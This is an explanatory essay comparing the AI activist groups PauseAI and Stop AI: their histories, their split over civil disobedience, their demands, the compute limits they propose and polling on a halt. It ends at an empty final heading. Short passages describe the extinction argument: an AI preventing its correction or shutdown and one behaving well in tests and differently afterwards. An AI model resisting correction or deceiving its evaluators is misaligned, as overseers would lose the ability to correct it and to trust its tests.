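# "Pause" versus "Stop": how AI activist groups frame their demand

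## Where PauseAI and Stop AI came from

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that want governments to halt the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence because they fear it could lead to human extinction. The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI, now an international network, wants the halt to last until such systems can be built safely and kept under democratic control. Two former PauseAI volunteers, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, started Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Stop AI is much smaller and wants a permanent ban. Its members have broken the law while campaigning for the ban, whereas PauseAI keeps its protests legal.

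### The fear behind both groups

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Campaigners also talk about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A system at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it.

The argument that such systems could kill or disempower humanity starts from the technical problem that developers have no reliable way to make sure a system's goals match what people value. While the system is weaker than its makers, they can notice and correct a mismatch. A system that plans better than they do might prevent the correction, because it can't reach its goal if it is switched off or altered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a powerful AI told to make as many paperclips as possible,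 which gets rid of people because they are in the way. The argument applies even if the AI doesn't hate anyone and isn't aware. Reichstadter told the journalist Farahn Morgan that AI systems could become powerful enough to control the world "even without consciousness" (Morgan 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

Other people in the movement worry more about human misuse, such as an engineered disease or a war, or about a slow loss of control in which people and governments hand over one decision after another to AI. Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is, with some regarding extinction by AI as little more than fantasy and others as close to certain. But the worry had respected backers by the time the activists organised. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic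 and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### From an open letter to PauseAI

The word "pause" entered the debate in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Training is the long and expensive computation by which a model learns from data. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the companies did not stop.

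Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and that spring he put his job as head of a software firm on hold to organise people. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he took the new group's name from the letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The letter asked for a six-month pause, but PauseAI attached its pause to a condition and set no end date, so from the start it has asked for something longer and less definite.

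PauseAI's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to its *About Us* page, the group then protested at the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023 and at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and held coordinated demonstrations before the next summit, in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, counted thirteen countries taking part in these last demonstrations, including the United States, Brazil and Germany.

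PauseAI is active in many countries but remains small. In a 2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes wrote that it was present in more than fifteen countries and had spent under $600,000 in total since 2023. They described a London protest with 300 participants as the largest AI safety protest up to then, and said the money in hand would last until October 2026. These are the organisation's own figures, given to potential donors, though it had little reason to understate the size of the protest.

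### National groups and PauseAI US

PauseAI is a federation of one international legal entity, PauseAI Global, and national groups that typically have their own website, legal entity and national strategy. PauseAI Global expects these groups to follow its general approach and adapt it to local conditions, and PauseAI's *National Groups* guide encourages them to raise money for their own activities. In its charter, PauseAI distinguishes informal local groups from chapters, which it formally recognises and gives more support in return for meeting its standards. PauseAI UK, one of the most prominent national groups, nevertheless relied on money from PauseAI Global that would run out in mid-2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

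PauseAI US is a separate non-profit from PauseAI, so the name "PauseAI" in an American news story may refer to either organisation. Its founder, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare. Foom Magazine's *The moral critic of the AI industry* dates the founding loosely to 2023 or 2024. Elmore has traced the idea to the same open letter that inspired Meindertsma. Her stated aim is very close to PauseAI's. In a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, she describes it as an international treaty to pause frontier AI until representative oversight is in place and development can continue safely.

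For some time PauseAI nevertheless listed Elmore's organisation as a national group alongside those of Germany, Kenya and other countries. By 2026 da Rui and Fournes opened their appeal by noting that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Later that year the international body withdrew its endorsement of the American leadership, according to the title of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The distinction also matters for the history of Stop AI, because most of the record of that group's origin comes from Elmore and PauseAI US, not the international network.

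### The split of 2024

Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name "No AGI". Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes Stop AI as having grown out of the "No AGI" hashtag. On 12 February 2024, he and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported that dozens of people took part and that both groups wanted OpenAI to stop working on advanced systems and end its relationship with the military. Both also wanted the development of AGI slowed or even stopped.

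Reichstadter had already protested over other causes. In 2022 he went on hunger strike over climate change outside a county mayor's offices in Miami, and a few weeks later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. In an undated build of its website, PauseAI named him as leader of its Mass Mobilization Team, whose job was to help people start local groups, so the network lost one of its organisers in the split.

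These people disagreed about civil disobedience, the practice of openly breaking the law without violence to press a political demand. Examples include blocking a door and holding a sit-in, where protesters occupy a place and refuse to leave. The subject had come up inside PauseAI before the founders of Stop AI split off. In May 2024, Matt Reynolds reported in WIRED on an argument among PauseAI members about sit-ins, under the headline *Protesters Are Fighting to Stop AI, but They're Split on How to Do It*.

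There are three main accounts of how the argument ended. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman in April 2026, explaining that Kirchner and Reichstadter had pushed for illegal civil disobedience.

PauseAI US had given a more impersonal version five months earlier, in a public statement in November 2025. The statement came after OpenAI kept its staff indoors for fear of an attack by Kirchner, as reported in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. PauseAI US said Stop AI formed because PauseAI's leaders would not allow the two men to carry out illegal direct actions, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. It did not mention an expulsion. It added that it had not worked with Stop AI since.

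In the founders' account, which reached the public through reporters, they left PauseAI because they wanted to do more. Kaitlyn Tiffany wrote in The Atlantic in December 2025 that Kirchner and others, who had met on PauseAI's online chat server, thought its genteel approach was not enough. They turned to *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp that catalogues tactics such as sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, similarly reports that the pair bonded over civil resistance and, because PauseAI did not allow it, formed a group that did.

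These accounts fit together fairly well. Leaders refused permission, the two men would not give up the idea, and one side then ended the relationship. It is harder to say which side, because Elmore headed the American organisation, Reichstadter's post was in the international one, and Kirchner had a banner of his own before any break. PauseAI US and Elmore also gave their versions while reporters were asking about threats or violence against OpenAI, when PauseAI US had every reason to stress how early and firmly it had broken with Stop AI. Tiffany could not reach Kirchner, who had disappeared. I would put more weight on the point all the accounts share, that the quarrel was about breaking the law.

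Nobody in these accounts leaves over how long the halt should last. The question does not seem to have been pressing in February 2024, when people who would later stand for "pause" and "stop" marched on OpenAI together with the same demands. Yet the groups' names differ on exactly this point, since a pause eventually ends and Stop AI wants a permanent ban. The difference also appears in a 2024 press release from Stop AI's first year, quoted by WIRED. In it, Kirchner remarked that PauseAI might look radical to people who work in technology but not to the general public, "and neither is stopping AGI development altogether". He evidently saw a complete stop as a further step that ordinary people would accept.

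A group could demand a permanent ban without breaking the law, or block doors to demand a temporary halt. But of these two groups, Stop AI makes the longer demand and also uses the more disruptive methods. This makes it hard to tell how much of any difference in their popularity or recruitment comes from the word "stop" and how much comes from blocking doors.

The two groups also drew their members from different circles. Transformer notes that Elmore and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, came out of the established AI safety community and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the research on AI risk. That community has traditionally worked with laboratories and policymakers and worried about being taken seriously. Stop AI found people at other protests, among activists for whom arrest is a familiar part of campaigning. Wynd Kaufmyn,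 one of its organisers, met the founders at a pro-Palestine demonstration and told Morgan that for her the cause was about being "anti-establishment".

### Who leads the groups now

Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI from day to day, but he chairs the board. Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French group, took over as chief executive of PauseAI Global in late 2025, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Elmore still heads PauseAI US.

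Neither founder of Stop AI is still in the group. Its members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as leader in October 2025. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore, who spoke to Goldman. Kaufmyn sat on its leadership council early in 2026 and received a short jail sentence that summer for helping to blockade OpenAI, as reported in Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

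Stop AI expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly assaulted Hall. Accounts of Reichstadter's exit differ. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 "amid internal disputes", whereas Stop AI said in an April 2026 post, quoted by Goldman, that both founders had been removed in 2025. These may be the two sides' accounts of the same event. If Morgan's date is right, Reichstadter had already left when he began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices on 1 September 2025, which Transformer and others have counted among Stop AI's actions.

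## Reading the demand: what is halted, for how long, and what would end it

"Pause" and "stop" are labels for demands that each run to several pages. Readers can compare these demands, or judge a similar one from another group, by asking what would have to halt, above what threshold, until when, and who decides. The last two answers give the exit condition, which is what would have to be true for the halt to end and who judges whether it is true. A conditional pause has an exit condition but no fixed end date, while a permanent ban has neither.

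### PauseAI's conditional pause

PauseAI's public statement calls for an international treaty to pause the training of the strongest general-purpose models "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. Until September 2025, the statement called for a "temporary" pause. PauseAI removed the word because some people took it as a prediction that safety would come soon. It described the change as a clarification and told signers they could withdraw their names. Older texts support the claim that its position had not changed. The October 2024 version of its longer proposal did not include "temporary" (PauseAI, 2024). PauseAI had added the word by February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025), but the clause beginning with "until" was the same in both versions.

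In the February 2025 version, the pause covers any general model that exceeds any of three thresholds: 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 10^25 computing operations during training, or an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86%, and in 2024 the third threshold was GPT-4's abilities rather than a test score. The pause excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

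PauseAI's *FAQ* says almost all existing AI would stay legal. That claim was easier to make when GPT-4 was new. Today's leading chatbots are all far more capable than GPT-4, so under the proposal no company could train a successor to any of them without a guarantee of safety. PauseAI does not, however, ask anyone to destroy existing models.

An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, would approve training runs and the release of new models. By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had added a political check that would let a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries veto the release of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the values its makers had given it. The statement's "democratic control" would therefore lie with governments, some of which are not democratic.

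PauseAI is less consistent about the safety half of its condition. In the statement, people must "know how" to build the systems safely; in the proposal, safety must be "guaranteed"; and in the FAQ, the systems must be "provably safe". Engineers could know how to build a safe system without being able to prove that it is safe. PauseAI also accepts that the pause might never end. It writes that alignment, the problem of matching an AI system's goals to people's, may be unsolvable, and that in this case "we should never allow training of such systems".

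### Stop AI's permanent ban

Stop AI set out its demands in the *Stop AI Proposal*, which was online by September 2025. The group has since changed leaders, and the current ones may not endorse all of it. Stop AI opens by asking governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, but its detailed demands also cover much less capable systems. Governments would force companies to destroy every existing general-purpose model and never build another. Stop AI counts any model at least as capable as GPT-4 as general-purpose, which includes all the chatbots in everyday use. It argues that a model that can learn tasks nobody programmed into it might learn to do AI research, and then improve itself into a superintelligence.

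Stop AI also wants governments to break up the companies that make such models and to track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. Members of a profession could vote to keep AI tools out of their work. The group also wants a complete ban on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and the destruction of all existing material of this kind. It cites faked videos of politicians, sexual images of real people, scams and the use of artists' work without permission. These are serious harms, but the fear of extinction gives no reason to delete old AI-generated pictures. Someone who joins Stop AI's campaign because of extinction is also asked to support a ban that, read literally, would cover machine translation.

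Stop AI wants a new US federal agency to protect the public from AI. Its staff could not profit from AI and would need enough expertise to assess new systems without a company's help. "Most importantly", they must believe that controlling AGI is impossible, because Stop AI thinks they would otherwise fail to enforce the ban. But officials can enforce a law without sharing its authors' view of an open scientific question. A permanent ban has no exit condition for the agency to judge, and this requirement would make it unlikely that anyone inside the agency ever proposed one. It would also exclude the experts best placed to notice if the belief turned out to be wrong.

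### The arithmetic of the compute limits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a model learns. For an ordinary neural network, a common rule of thumb is six operations per connection for each item of data, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Larger networks and more data both raise the total. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, but people often write both this speed and the training total as "FLOPS", which makes them easy to mix up.

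Stop AI proposes two limits. Governments would immediately destroy any neural network trained with more than 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 took. They would then lower the cap to 10^12, to allow for improvements that let developers get the same ability from less computing. This worry is reasonable. PauseAI also expects dangerous training runs to become possible on consumer hardware one day, and it suggests restricting the publication of new training methods and the improvement of chips.

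But the second limit is lower than the first by a factor of 10^13, or ten trillion. Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a modern AI chip:

- It reaches 10^12 operations in 10^12 ÷ 10^15 = 0.001 seconds.
- It reaches 10^25 operations in 10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 12 days.

A limit of one thousandth of a second of computing on one chip would outlaw nearly every neural network in use, including the medical image recognition that PauseAI explicitly exempts. Stop AI says the cap would still allow some innovation in tools built for a single field, but even a small network from 1998 would exceed it. LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues designed to read handwritten digits, had about 340,000 connections and was trained by going through 60,000 images about 20 times. At six operations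 per connection per image, its training took roughly 2.4 × 10^12 operations, more than twice the cap. Stop AI acknowledges that removing existing neural networks could make infrastructure collapse, but it considers collapse better than extinction.

The mistake seems to come from a comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Stop AI describes 10^12 operations as similar in power to Watson's 80 teraFLOPS. But Watson's figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, so the machine passed the proposed lifetime total in an eightieth of a second. In a month at that speed, a computer would perform about 2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 200 million times the cap. A legislator who copied the lower number into a bill would therefore ban far more than Stop AI says it wants to, though this is not an argument against a limit at 10^25.

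### The argument for "never"

Stop AI argues that AGI development should be halted permanently because no experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever and never come to want something that leads to human extinction. Without such proof, the group says, benefits like a cure for cancer do not justify building AGI, so "we should never build it."

The first step is true, but it applies to every technology. An experiment covers a limited number of cases over a limited time, so it cannot prove that something will be safe forever. Nobody has shown by experiment that any vaccine, aeroplane or dam will always be safe. If the lack of such proof were reason enough to forbid one technology, that would be a reason to forbid all of them.

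Stop AI can answer that AGI failures are different. Investigators can study a plane crash and make the next plane safer, but nobody would be left to study an extinction, and Stop AI believes that nobody could switch off a superintelligence once it was running. The word "forever" also gives the argument some support, because a risk that people would accept for one year could be intolerable if it were permanent. If an AGI carried a constant 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it would keep rising towards certainty.

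This is a much better argument, and it justifies a far stricter standard for AGI than for aeroplanes. But it doesn't justify never building AGI, because the dispute is now about how likely extinction is rather than whether safety can be proved. The yearly risk could fall, for instance, if people learn more about the systems they run. To justify a permanent ban, Stop AI needs one of two further claims. The first is that no amount of research could bring the risk low enough, which is the same belief it would require the regulator's staff to hold. The second is that any chance of extinction, however small, outweighs every benefit. That principle is hard to apply consistently, since a world without AGI also carries some risk of extinction, for example from engineered pandemics, which a safe AGI might help to prevent.

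The underlying disagreement is about whether the control problem can be solved. Someone convinced that it cannot be solved has good grounds for a permanent ban, while someone who only doubts that it can be has grounds for a long halt that ends when a demanding condition is met.

### Whether the pause could ever end

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, has objected that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe before it exists. If he is right, a pause whose exit condition is proof of safety would be a permanent ban, because developers could not get the proof without building the system the pause prohibits.

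Ball's objection is strong against "provably safe", at least if the proof has to come from tests on the finished system, but weaker against "know how to build them safely". Engineers know how to build a safe bridge before it exists, from theory, tests of the parts and experience with smaller bridges. A regulator could treat AI the same way, by permitting a training run slightly above the current ceiling, studying the result for as long as necessary and raising the ceiling only if the evidence was good. PauseAI's agency, with its power to approve and oversee training runs, could work like this.

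Evidence from small steps is less reliable for AI than for bridges. A bridge carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI system that can outplan its overseers might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. PauseAI fears this danger and warns against relying entirely on tests of models. Its condition therefore makes sense, but PauseAI has not settled what evidence would satisfy that condition, and much would depend on the judgement of the people running the agency.

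If safety is never shown, the two groups want the same outcome for the most powerful systems, because PauseAI says nobody should ever train them in that case. But Stop AI's demand would also remove existing models and AI-generated material at the start, while PauseAI's would leave them in place and have the agency meet regularly to review progress in safety research. Stop AI regards that research as futile, calling AI safety "an illusion".

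Officials under commercial or military pressure might end a conditional pause too early by declaring its condition met. A permanent ban might make humanity give up a cure for cancer even after someone had found a way to build AGI safely. Even a permanent ban could end under pressure, because a later legislature can repeal the law and a state can leave a treaty.

### Wordings that mix a ban with a pause

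Other campaigners and politicians have combined the two ideas, and the noun they choose does not reliably show what they are asking for. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute reported that the signers want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Because it could be lifted under those conditions, the prohibition is a conditional pause. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

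The Statement uses a harsher word than PauseAI does but would stop less. It applies only to superintelligence and sets no compute limit, so companies could keep training better models until one plausibly came close to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, noting that the Statement doesn't call for pausing now or for ending work on ordinary AI. Its condition for ending the halt is also weaker than "provably safe", since scientists can reach a consensus without a proof, but no one is assigned to decide when they have reached one.

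Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

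*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause half covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold both activist groups use. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. This exit condition is administrative and would not require anyone to show that advanced AI was safe. A president could end the pause sooner by appointing staff quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

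The threshold for the ban half is harder to identify. Sanders and Casar's first summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI. By Stan's account, the bill as introduced applies to a system that beats people in most tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also forbids any system with a "precursor" trait. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

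Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the sponsors had described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to the bill, but its reading follows from the sponsors' own words. If the leading models already have a forbidden trait, the bill's permanent ban would keep them illegal after the temporary pause ended. However, the sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might make a modified model legal again.

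People can also support a temporary pause but oppose a permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for a number of years. He opposed the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban was permanent and applied to one country.

### A six-week delay

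Without an exit condition, a "pause" can be very small. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the reasons, which were to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment. The post used the word "paused", but Amodei wrote "delayed" and in the same essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

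This has little in common with PauseAI's demand on the four questions. Anthropic held back one stage of work on one model. Smaller research continued, the halted work could resume in January, and the company alone would decide whether it had met its own standard. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would instead take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination.

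Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect would be small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe course is to stop the car.

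Anthropic's six-week pause was not a response to PauseAI, and it would not satisfy PauseAI's statement, because nobody yet claims to know how to build these systems safely. But if a petition or placard asked a company only to "pause AI", Anthropic could say that it had already done so.

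## Choosing the word: effects on recruitment and public support

A campaigner choosing between the two demands also wants to know which will attract more public support and more recruits. PauseAI and Stop AI seek different kinds of support because they expect to win in different ways.

### How each group expects to win

PauseAI thinks politicians already hear good arguments for restricting AI but have no voters pressing them to act. In their 2026 appeal, da Rui and Fournes recalled a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but wanted more public support first. PauseAI therefore tries to organise worried people into a group that politicians can see and count, and hopes this will eventually produce a treaty. It wants supporters from across the political spectrum, so it tries to look mainstream and reasonable. Da Rui and Fournes see the pause as a means to an end and would back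 a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, but they think a movement needs one clear demand.

PauseAI welcomes people whose main worry isn't human extinction. In 2026 it ran a campaign about jobs to bring people into the conversation about extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances.

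PauseAI objects to being called "anti-AI". Da Rui and Fournes list a reputation as Luddites among the ways their movement could fail, and they are wary of the hostility and occasional violence they see among people who oppose AI in general. PauseAI may lose some recruits by avoiding the label. At a PauseAI US conference in Washington in 2026, a local organiser described collecting signatures from passers-by who saw "AI" on the banner and asked whether the group was for or against it. When the answer was something like "anti-AI", many signed at once. This is only an anecdote, and signing a petition is much easier than joining a group.

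Stop AI wants 3.5% of the population to join peaceful protests, or about 12 million of the roughly 343 million people in the United States. The 3.5% figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. With Maria Stephan, Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak.

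Chenoweth has since acknowledged two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, and has warned against treating the figure as a guarantee. Few campaigns grew that large, so the rule is based on a small number of cases. Most successful nonviolent campaigns won with fewer people.

The figure probably does not apply to a demand for a new law. A dictator can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying, which becomes more likely when their own relatives are in the crowd. An elected government that refuses to ban AI does not face the same danger, so it might ignore 12 million protesters. It might also give in to far fewer, since it would stay in power either way. European campaigners against genetically modified crops, helped by allies in several governments, won a de facto moratorium on new approvals in the late 1990s without any march on this scale. A protest by 12 million Americans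 also could not make China stop.

### How large the groups are

Most figures for PauseAI come from its own posts, including the appeal and its November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

| Date | What PauseAI counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | People at the first protest | A handful |
| About spring 2025 | People at PauseAI UK's largest protest so far | Fewer than 50 |
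| June 2025 | Volunteers at a training conference in London | About 60 |
| November 2025 | National groups | 15 |
| February 2026 | People at a training conference in Brussels | About 80 |
| February 2026 | People at the London march | About 300 |
| Mid-2026 | National groups | More than 15 |
| Mid-2026 | People applying to volunteer each month | About 200 |

The protests grew quickly, but the number of national groups hardly changed between November and mid-2026. PauseAI's total membership is uncertain. Da Rui and Fournes write of "thousands of supporters and volunteers" and admit that until 2026 they could not track how many people took part in a campaign. The French group, which they present as a model for the others, has just over a hundred paying members.

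PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and it hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. At that rate, growing from the 300 people at the February march to a million would take about 11.7 doublings, or nearly seven years, until around the end of 2032. PauseAI UK expects a serious AI accident to bring people out much sooner. Starting from 300 also overstates PauseAI's own turnout. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the present harms of AI, and says the two groups were there in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 of the marchers came for PauseAI.

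PauseAI is short of money. Da Rui and Fournes estimated that the international organisation needs $300,000 a year to survive, and asked for about $1 million a year to grow. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and its 2026 appeal initially raised about £5,000. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, had three employees and about 30 local groups in mid-2026, and hoped to have 75 groups within the year.

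Stop AI has no reliable public membership count, but few people have taken part in its known actions, so it is far short of 12 million.

None of this growth can be credited to the word "pause". AI became much more capable over the same period, and PauseAI UK expects AI progress to be its main source of recruits. The group values having its demand in its name because people who are worried about AI can find it easily and its leaders cannot quietly weaken the demand, but the name "Stop AI" has both advantages too.

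Research on other movements suggests that the slogan may matter less than who passes it on. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organising. Because McAdam studied only people who had already applied, he could not rule out that a slogan affects who applies.

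### What the politicians signed

PauseAI's best-known success with politicians is an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which about 60 British politicians signed in August 2025. After the company released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, the signatories criticised it for breaking its safety commitments, but they did not ask it to pause anything.

A couple of months later, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter helped, though it cannot show this. In Germany, 152 professors signed a PauseAI statement, but it called on the government to support "red lines" for AI, which is also a smaller demand than a pause. It is fair to conclude that the name "PauseAI" does not put off every politician or professor, but the signatures on the letter and the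 statement are not evidence that the signatories want a pause.

### What the polls asked

Many polls ask only about speed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought too slowly. The 64% included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Many of the people who think AI is moving too fast may want nothing stronger than safety tests.

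A September 2026 poll looks worse for Stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* ran under a headline that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". This is also awkward for PauseAI, because a pause stops development completely while it lasts.

Polls that ask about an actual halt find large majorities in favour. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67% of 1,509 adults in favour and 16% opposed. The question described "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". This condition for ending the pause is much easier to meet than PauseAI's, since a government could pass regulations without anyone knowing how to make AI safe.

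The most quoted number comes from a poll of 2,000 adults that the research firm Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025 and the Future of Life Institute published alongside its call for a prohibition. The institute reported that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it has been shown to be safe and controllable. That figure combines support for a permanent ban with support for a conditional pause. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% for "not until it is safe". Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "extreme risks" and "enormous benefits", and had reviewed lists of reasons for and against building it.

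The same respondents were less keen on a permanent ban for "expert-level AI", meaning systems about as good as skilled professionals. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% said nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe. Stop AI's proposed ban starts far lower, at the level of GPT-4, and would probably be even less popular, although the pollsters did not ask about it. In a separate question, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Some who answered "never" about superhuman AI probably support a pause too, because otherwise the 64% would have to include everyone who answered "not until it is safe" and more than four-fifths of those who gave neither answer.

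How popular a halt appears also depends on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was labelled "Ban" but described a strict conditional pause. It would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

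*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters preferred the "Ban" to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred "regulatory guardrails" to the "Ban" by 66% to 21%. The description of the "Ban" was almost identical both times. The institute concluded that voters were rejecting the lack of rules more than they were calling for a ban.

That seems right but incomplete, because the guardrails option was very attractive. It required companies to build in protections that would stop people from making bioweapons with AI and keep AI from "evading human control". PauseAI's case rests on the claim that nobody yet knows how to do the second of these. A voter who believed the guardrails would work had little reason to choose a ban. In the same poll of 1,007 people, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control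 them". This is also a conditional halt, but it covers only smarter-than-human systems, and the question didn't offer a competing policy. A campaigner could honestly quote either the 82% or the 21% figure from this poll.

Newer polls do not separate the two demands either. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill that contains both a pause and a ban. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, a position compatible with either demand.

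### The missing experiment

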